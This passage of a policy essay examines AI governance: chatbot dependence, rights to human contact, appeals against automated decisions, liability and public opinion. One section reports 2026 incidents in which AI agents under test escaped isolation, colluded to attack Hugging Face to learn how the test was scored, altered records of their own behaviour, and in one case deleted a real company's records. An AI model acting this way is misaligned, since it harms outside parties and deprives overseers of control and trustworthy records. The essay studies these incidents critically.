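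Unlike the Dutch parents, these users could object publicly and cancel their subscriptions, and for a while this worked. But they had no right to keep the model or move it to another company, and OpenAI restored it by choice. Their position resembles the one Pettit describes, in which someone gets what she wants only as long as the other side is willing. Losing a chatbot may not be serious enough to call this domination, since most users could switch to one of several competitors, though not to the same "personality".

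The AI Act would not have prevented any of this. These users already knew they were talking to AI, and the rules on general-purpose models do not require a company to keep a model available or to give notice before removing it.

### Dependence on other chatbots

Users of other chatbots describe similar experiences on the discussion site Reddit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 and used language models to assign each post a main theme. The themes most closely connected with dependence were:

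- addiction, dependence and the displacement of relationships (176 posts, or 14.9%);
- relapse, recovery and support (153, or 12.9%);
- coping strategies and self-help (72, or 6.1%).

Only 20 posts were mainly about privacy and control of one's account, although privacy often ranks near the top of people's concerns in surveys. Fears about AI escaping human control or wiping out humanity were the theme of 146 posts.

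These percentages can't be estimates for chatbot users in general, because Zhu and colleagues took the posts from two forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. The choice of forums largely determined the topics. The percentages also work out as shares of about 1,185 posts, less than half the number collected.

The study is more useful for showing what dependence feels like. One user described a long emotional dependence on an AI system, followed by distress after the platform changed. Software that rated the emotions in this post scored disgust highest (0.22), followed by fear (0.16), with sadness at only 0.06. If these scores are accurate, the user felt let down by the company more than bereaved. This is only one post, though, and emotion-rating software makes mistakes.

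Unlike the claimant subject to the benefits office's system, people who come to depend on a chatbot in this way chose to start using it. They might want help to cut down, or a promise that a companion won't disappear without warning, neither of which has much to do with appeals or consultation.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, several AI companies found that models had left the environments their operators had put them in, which had not happened in the other three cases. The models that left were AI *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves using other software. During tests of their hacking ability, some of them broke into the systems of real organisations.

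In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognised that this went beyond their task.

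The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations, all small, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. A benefits system that altered its records in this way would undermine appeals.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. The exact counts may change, but the main finding doesn't depend on them.

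In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which would make them problems with how the systems were used. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Within two months, the developer's main explanation of the same facts had moved from how it ran the tests towards how the models behaved. First accounts of such incidents should be treated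 with care, even when companies give them in good faith.

The test setup and the models' behavior both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it also argues that a model should behave well even when other protections fail. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training may explain some of that improvement, but 30% is still alarming.

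This case is strong evidence that model safety is not a side issue. Hugging Face did not buy the agents, depend on them or ask them for a decision, so a right of appeal or a second supplier would not have helped it. It needed the models not to attack it, or their developer to be able to contain them. In Luhmann's terms, Hugging Face faced a danger that came from a risk OpenAI took. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

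The AI Act's safety rules did not prevent the incidents either. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Safety testing also carries risks. Anthropic's incidents happened during a type of test it regularly runs before releasing a model, with the usual safeguards switched off. Its other pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. More testing would have helped only if the tests had been safer.

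### The legal response

American states acted within weeks. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

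California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

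California Attorney General Bonta's case rests on what people at OpenAI decided. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

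This is close to the argument that decisions and power matter more than the machine. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments", which is a complaint about a power imbalance. Yet the failures Bonta alleges are missing safeguards, weak containment and poor monitoring. Someone can hold a company's leaders responsible and still mainly want them to make safer models.

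The European response has been slower. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

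The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, Europe's most detailed safety law would have a gap where models are newest and have the fewest safeguards.

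### Whether the incidents worried the public

Public worry about AI rose in the autumn of 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In the poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain after a week of public warnings about the technology.

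The timing is consistent with the idea that the incidents alarmed people, but politicians and AI researchers were also issuing warnings, and some people were worried about their jobs. To isolate the effect of the incidents, pollsters would have needed to question the same people just before and just after the news, and preferably ask whether they had heard it. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans also suggests that people interpreted the news partly through their politics, since both groups had access to the same facts.

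Most Britons were wary of unsupervised AI agents well before any had attacked a company. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, and only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. In the same survey, 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

If the incidents did increase worry, that would be evidence that failures of model safety matter to the public. It would not show that people had become less worried about control, or that safer models would bring overall worry back down. Some of the public's negative feeling is also about the companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. People's everyday concerns may also have changed less than the headlines did. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about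 AI* reports that privacy and trust are central to those concerns, and that half of Britons use AI every week anyway.

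## Rules that would address use, dependence and power

A benefits office could comply with every article of the AI Act and still leave most of the claimant's complaints unresolved. Other laws address some of them, but mostly for consumers rather than benefit claimants. Some remedies, such as a right to speak to a human, have passed in several legislatures, while others, such as a public share in AI profits, are still mainly ideas.

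### A right to deal with a human

More than 73% of Americans want a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) takes this figure from a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, in which even people who view AI most positively wanted the right. The figure is good evidence that many people share the claimant's first complaint. But few people mention anything like it when describing their fears in their own words, so they may not think of it until asked. The figure also doesn't show how much longer they would wait for a payment in order to talk to a person.

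The European consumer organisation BEUC (2023) asked for "a right to a human interlocutor". EU law now gives this right to people who buy financial services online. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), a customer facing a chatbot or similar tool can insist on dealing with a person before signing a contract, and afterwards "in justified cases". The rule has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes how Ireland wrote it into national law.

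Spain has gone further by barring companies from relying on answering machines or similar devices alone, according to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026). A customer who asks for a person on the phone should get one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Californians will be able to demand a human customer service agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment scheduled within one business day.

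The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed its right to a human contact person in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some breaches, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), but Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

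These laws cover customers, who can often switch to another company if theirs uses a chatbot to avoid them. The laws wouldn't help the claimant, who has no alternative. Extending the right to public offices would be simple to draft but expensive to run, because officials can't decide claims while they are answering the phone. Spanish companies also have to assess their service every year, pay for an accredited audit and keep records for five years, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*.

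A more serious objection is that the person who answers may have no power to change the decision. A claimant could get through within a legal limit of three minutes and still reach someone who only reads the computer's decision back to her. She also has to know about the right and have the energy to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do*, similarly argues that the Digital Fairness Act as a whole leaves too much of the work to users.

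### Appeals and limits on automated decisions

A right of appeal gives the claimant someone who can change the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to providing this right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people sometimes call it the "Kafka provision". In principle, the article bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

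The ban doesn't apply if the person consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A benefits office would normally rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR doesn't list these safeguards, so a claimant's right to appeal depends largely on her country's law.

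The larger gap is that the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that systems which supplement human judgement appear to escape it, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the view that the ban therefore affects very few automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A benefits office might still avoid the ban by having one tired official review the system's decisions.

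Britain, by contrast, now permits most solely automated decisions by default under its Data (Use and Access) Act, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), as long as the people affected receive information and can respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Critics say the new rules encourage organisations to involve a human for show. But a claimant could be better off with an automated decision and a working appeal than with a ban that the office handling her claim easily avoids.

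California legislators passed a bill that would stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system. If an employer relied *primarily* on such a system, a human would have to corroborate its output. No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

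The public seems to agree with the principle. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Yet 72% had used a major AI tool, so most were probably not rejecting the technology altogether.

Human oversight may not give people what they want from it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that most of it shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Rules that assume reliable oversight create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers escape blame when an algorithm does harm. AI has changed a great deal since 2021, but more accurate systems give overseers even less practice at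 catching errors.

This objection is much stronger against routine oversight than against appeals. An overseer looks at hundreds of files, most of them correct, and has no particular reason to stop at the wrong one. An appeal starts with a person who thinks the decision is wrong and may have a document that the system never received. In Britain, claimants have won well over half of the disability-benefit cases that independent tribunals heard in recent years. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that most decisions were wrong. It does show that an independent reviewer can change outcomes if the rules allow it. In the Dutch childcare scandal, for years the rules did not allow it.

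### Liability

Liability law addresses the worry that nobody will pay when AI does harm. Victims often struggle to prove their case because the evidence is inside a company's systems. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes the directive as giving citizens legal rights against harmful AI. This slightly overstates its effect, because it would mostly have made existing claims easier to prove.

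The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can be an injury, including psychological harm, or the loss of property or data. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could claim compensation under the directive, but a claimant who lost three months of income support could not.

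In the United States, the argument is about whether a chatbot is a product. A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbot for months, killed himself. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026), the company argued that it was a service not covered by product-liability law and that the chatbot's words were protected as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on either ground.

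A bill in New Jersey would classify chatbots as consumer products. Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill has been with a committee since October. It protects the chatbot's users, so it would not help someone whom an official turned down on a chatbot's advice.

Product liability mainly affects how products are designed, because a company that has to pay for defects will try to sell fewer defective products. It therefore adds to safety rules more than it corrects their emphasis on design. To influence the benefits office's choices, a law would have to make the office itself pay for wrongful rejections and the hardship they cause.

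The usual objection to liability without fault is that it drives useful products off the market, or leaves only companies rich enough to pay. Insurance normally reduces this problem, but Parker (2025) reports in *Great (public) expectations* that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Parker blames legal uncertainty about the underlying models, which suggests that clear liability rules might make insurance easier to buy.

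### Exit plans, portable data and staff who can still do the work

A public office can reduce its dependence on a supplier most easily before it signs the contract, because it has little bargaining power once it can't pay claims without the system. It can require the supplier to hand over the office's records in a format that competitors can read, fix the price of renewal, and rehearse a change of supplier.

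Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. Lawmakers feared that the failure of one supplier could spread through the financial system. If a benefits office couldn't pay rent money for a month, the economy would be in less danger, but the emergency would be worse for claimants. The same rule could apply to benefits offices with few changes.

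The EU's Data Act also helps customers switch cloud services, including much of the AI software that suppliers run on their own computers. A supplier can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Switching charges become illegal in January 2027. Some of these rules don't apply to systems custom-built for one customer, and a benefits system may well be one of those. The office would get back its data but not the supplier's trained model, so it would still need another system or enough caseworkers.

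Preserving the caseworkers' skills is harder than moving the records. A study of Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that skills can fade quickly. After the centres introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But the doctors were experienced specialists who still did examinations, whereas an official who only approves the system's decisions gets much less practice.

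Airlines have a similar problem, and American regulators have advised them since 2013 to let pilots practise flying by hand. Caseworkers could practise on old claims, so that their training doesn't delay new ones.

The objection to making a city keep a quarter of its old staff is the cost. Cities buy AI systems partly to save on salaries, and the rule would cancel much of that saving. Taxpayers might reasonably prefer to spend the money on higher benefits. Opinion polls offer little guidance because they rarely include questions about staffing or contracts, although people in an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues felt less in control when they read that a government could no longer manage without AI.

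### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

An exit clause is useless if the customer has no other provider to switch to. Competition law is meant to preserve alternatives, and can stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. In December 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded competing AI chatbots from WhatsApp.

Such cases usually take years, so the EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses need in order to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users take their data to a competitor, and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its services, of a type listed in the Act, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The list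 adopted in 2022 includes virtual assistants and cloud computing, but doesn't mention generative AI.

If a chatbot counted as a virtual assistant, the people who lost GPT-4o could have taken a year of conversations to another company, but not the personality they missed. The benefits office would gain less, because a supplier with 500 public customers is far too small to be a gatekeeper. Its claimants would gain least, because they have only one benefits office, however many companies compete to sell it software.

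Europeans say they want less dependence on foreign suppliers. Parker reports a British poll of 1,928 adults in which fewer than a quarter disagreed that their government should prioritise UK AI companies, even if foreign products were more powerful. The rest were not all supporters, since they included people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

Competition can also work against safety. A company that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to release its next model before it finishes testing, and regulators have more companies to watch. A government that wants both more competitors and safer models would need minimum standards that apply to every company.

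### A public share in AI wealth

None of these rules would help someone whose employer replaces her with a system that works perfectly. Job loss was by far the most common fear in the study by Moreira and colleagues. A public share in AI wealth is the remedy that most directly addresses the lost income. A government could tax unusually high profits, or hold shares in AI companies through a public fund and pay everyone a dividend. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a voluntary version, the *windfall clause*, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary share of the world economy.

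The best-known working model is in Alaska, which has invested some of its oil revenue since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though it increased part-time work. Because the payments are small, this is little evidence of what would happen if people had to live on them.

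An AI company can move its profits to another country, whereas oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it. A country without large AI companies might have little to tax. A government that depends on revenue from AI profits also has a reason to regulate those companies leniently, which would make the power imbalance worse.

Money doesn't give people a say either. In Pettit's terms, people who depend on a dividend that politicians can cancel next year still have a master, though a kinder one. The dividend would still matter to a family that had lost its wages, and Americans who want the government to protect workers may care more about income than about who governs AI. But protecting workers could also mean protecting their jobs, so we can't tell from polls about it how many people would be satisfied with payments alone.

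### A say before adoption

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments have used them for abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. Their usual weakness is that governments don't have to follow the recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Amsterdam similarly went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check although the city's Participation Council opposed it.

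A city could give an assembly a real say by agreeing not to buy a system until the assembly had approved it, or by agreeing to hold a public council vote whenever the assembly objected. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes a similar process, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win approval in a democratic review before adopting the algorithm.

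Some laws already give people power over whether technology is adopted. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court found that a works council had no such right when staff used ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

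San Francisco adopted a rule in 2019 requiring its departments to get approval from elected supervisors before acquiring surveillance technology. Five years later, voters loosened the rule to let the police try out new technology for up to a year before getting that approval. When the public has a real say, it may approve things that campaigners oppose.

Evidence on whether people want this role is mixed. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. Respondents believed developers should involve citizens in designing AI, and there was strong consensus that users should be able to complain if a system ignores their rights. But when Moreira and colleagues made Americans choose between priorities, democratic AI development ranked near the bottom. People may like the idea of participation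 but prefer to spend the money on something else.

An assembly of 100 residents chosen by lot would probably include only a few people who live on income support, and the others may misjudge what claimants will accept, as non-claimants did in the research by Dong and colleagues. A city could reserve half the seats for claimants, but the assembly would then no longer resemble the population. Assemblies also take months to hold, so a city would have to save them for decisions as important as this one and not use them for minor tools such as spelling checkers.

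### "Safe before sale"

Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that the public's first demand is AI that is "safe before sale". In the Institute's poll of British adults in late 2025, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. The first question is better than most because it includes a drawback. Parker adds that checks before sale would speed up adoption, since hospitals, police forces and businesses hesitate to use products that nobody has independently examined.

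The results support putting safety first, but they also support further rules. In the same poll, almost three quarters agreed that government should restrict or ban some uses of AI on ethical or social grounds, even if those uses bring economic benefits. Governments can't identify those uses with a safety test. Support for powers that apply after a sale was at least as high as support for testing. Among respondents, 85% wanted government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, and 89% wanted them to be able to halt the use of tools that cause harm.

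The practical case for putting safety rules first may be stronger than the case based on public opinion, because testing one product is easier than inspecting every office that uses it. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year and warns of increasingly fragmented requirements. Many of those bills would regulate the product itself, so the fragmentation comes more from having 50 legislatures than from regulating use.

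Rights can also reduce the number of inspectors a regulator needs. A claimant who appeals alerts the office to a suspected error at no cost to the regulator, and an inspector could use 50 similar appeals in a month to decide where to look. This works only if enough claimants know their rights and have help to use them. Testing a system before sale protects claimants who never complain, which is a good reason to require testing as well as rights.

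In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI regulator, ways for people to get redress, and a law that covers the whole supply chain. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also wants the rules to be proportionate and to focus on the development and uses of AI that carry the greatest risks.

### The dispute over competitiveness

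Governments have been moving towards lighter rules. Parker notes that Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in 2024 but had not proposed a bill 18 months after winning the election. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed much of the AI Act. AlgoSoc counted 62 mentions of innovation in the European Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan of 2025, which mentions fundamental rights only in connection with the Act.

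Compliance costs burden small companies most, so strict rules can strengthen the large foreign suppliers that Europeans say they want to depend on less. Delaying a good system also harms claimants if it would pay their benefits weeks earlier.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) makes a similar case. In its survey of 3,727 British adults, 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity, while 38% said lack of trust in AI content was a barrier to using AI. The Institute worries that distrust will keep useful systems out of hospitals and public offices. It wants ministers to talk about specific benefits, such as quicker medical appointments, and to judge a system by whether it improves on an imperfect status quo. The Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle,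 which stands to gain if governments buy AI.

The Institute's recommendations are less one-sided than that might suggest. It asks for stronger regulators, fewer gaps in the law and public participation in choosing what AI is for. It also separates people who choose to use AI from people who are exposed to it through decisions about benefits, jobs or policing, and says the second group has little visibility or control. Still, the status-quo test has a weakness, because a benefits system that makes fewer errors than officials did would easily pass it without resolving any of the claimants' original complaints.

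AlgoSoc found that people in all six countries disagreed that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. When asked what regulation should protect, they most often chose human rights, but the question assumed there would be regulation, so the answers don't show how many people wanted less of it. Although many were ambivalent, respondents also favoured regulating only high-risk systems. That position is closer to the Commission's approach than to the view of participants in the study by Lima and colleagues, who wanted rules for all systems.

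British and American polls both found only minority support for lighter regulation of AI. In Parker's British poll, 38% of respondents thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules, and 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. When people could pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

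Liking AI doesn't seem to mean wanting fewer rules for it. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation. A University of Southern California survey, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), found that 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, close to the 76% among people who never use it. Supporters of rapid adoption sometimes hope that these attitudes will soften as people get used to AI. The Tony Blair Institute did find that 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users, but part of that gap must exist because people who like AI use it more.

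### When the public may be wrong

The Tony Blair Institute gives two cautionary examples of laws and markets following public fear. Genetically modified crops could help reduce hunger, but public suspicion has kept their market small in many countries. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011 raised fears of nuclear accidents, Germany decided to close its nuclear power plants and burned more fossil fuel. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that most of the social cost of the closures came from deaths caused by air pollution.

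Experts and institutes make mistakes too. The Tony Blair Institute's paper says that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, wrongly accused about 26,000 people, but that figure appears to come from the separate childcare benefits scandal. Benefit recipients who feared that Amsterdam's Smart Check would discriminate turned out to be right, despite the city's precautions.

Public opinion is also an unsteady guide. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, which is less time than it takes to write a law. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) show that political orientation shapes British attitudes to AI and its regulation, so a new government could answer to voters with different worries. Social Europe reports that many continental Europeans have not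 yet formed a view that lawmakers could follow.

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that understanding public attitudes helps policymakers write better rules. This is easier to accept for questions of value than for questions of fact. A test can measure how often a system wrongly rejects claims better than a poll can. But whether a machine should make the final decision about someone's income is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. People can also be mistaken about the facts behind their values, so someone who objects to the system because she thinks it rejects half of all claims might change her mind if she learned the real figure.

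Some remedies also do less harm than others if the public's fears turn out to be wrong. If a government bans a benefits system that works well, every claimant loses the faster payments. If it gives claimants a right of appeal instead, the office pays for some reviewers who rarely find an error. Public worry is therefore enough to justify an appeal or an exit plan on much weaker evidence of danger than a ban would need. People who dislike machines might still appeal against correct decisions, and the office would have to hire more reviewers to handle those appeals.

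Some of these protections, such as an independent appeal for people who claim income support, shouldn't depend on how many people are worried. Most voters will never claim it, just as most people don't expect to be arrested, but defendants still have the right to a lawyer.
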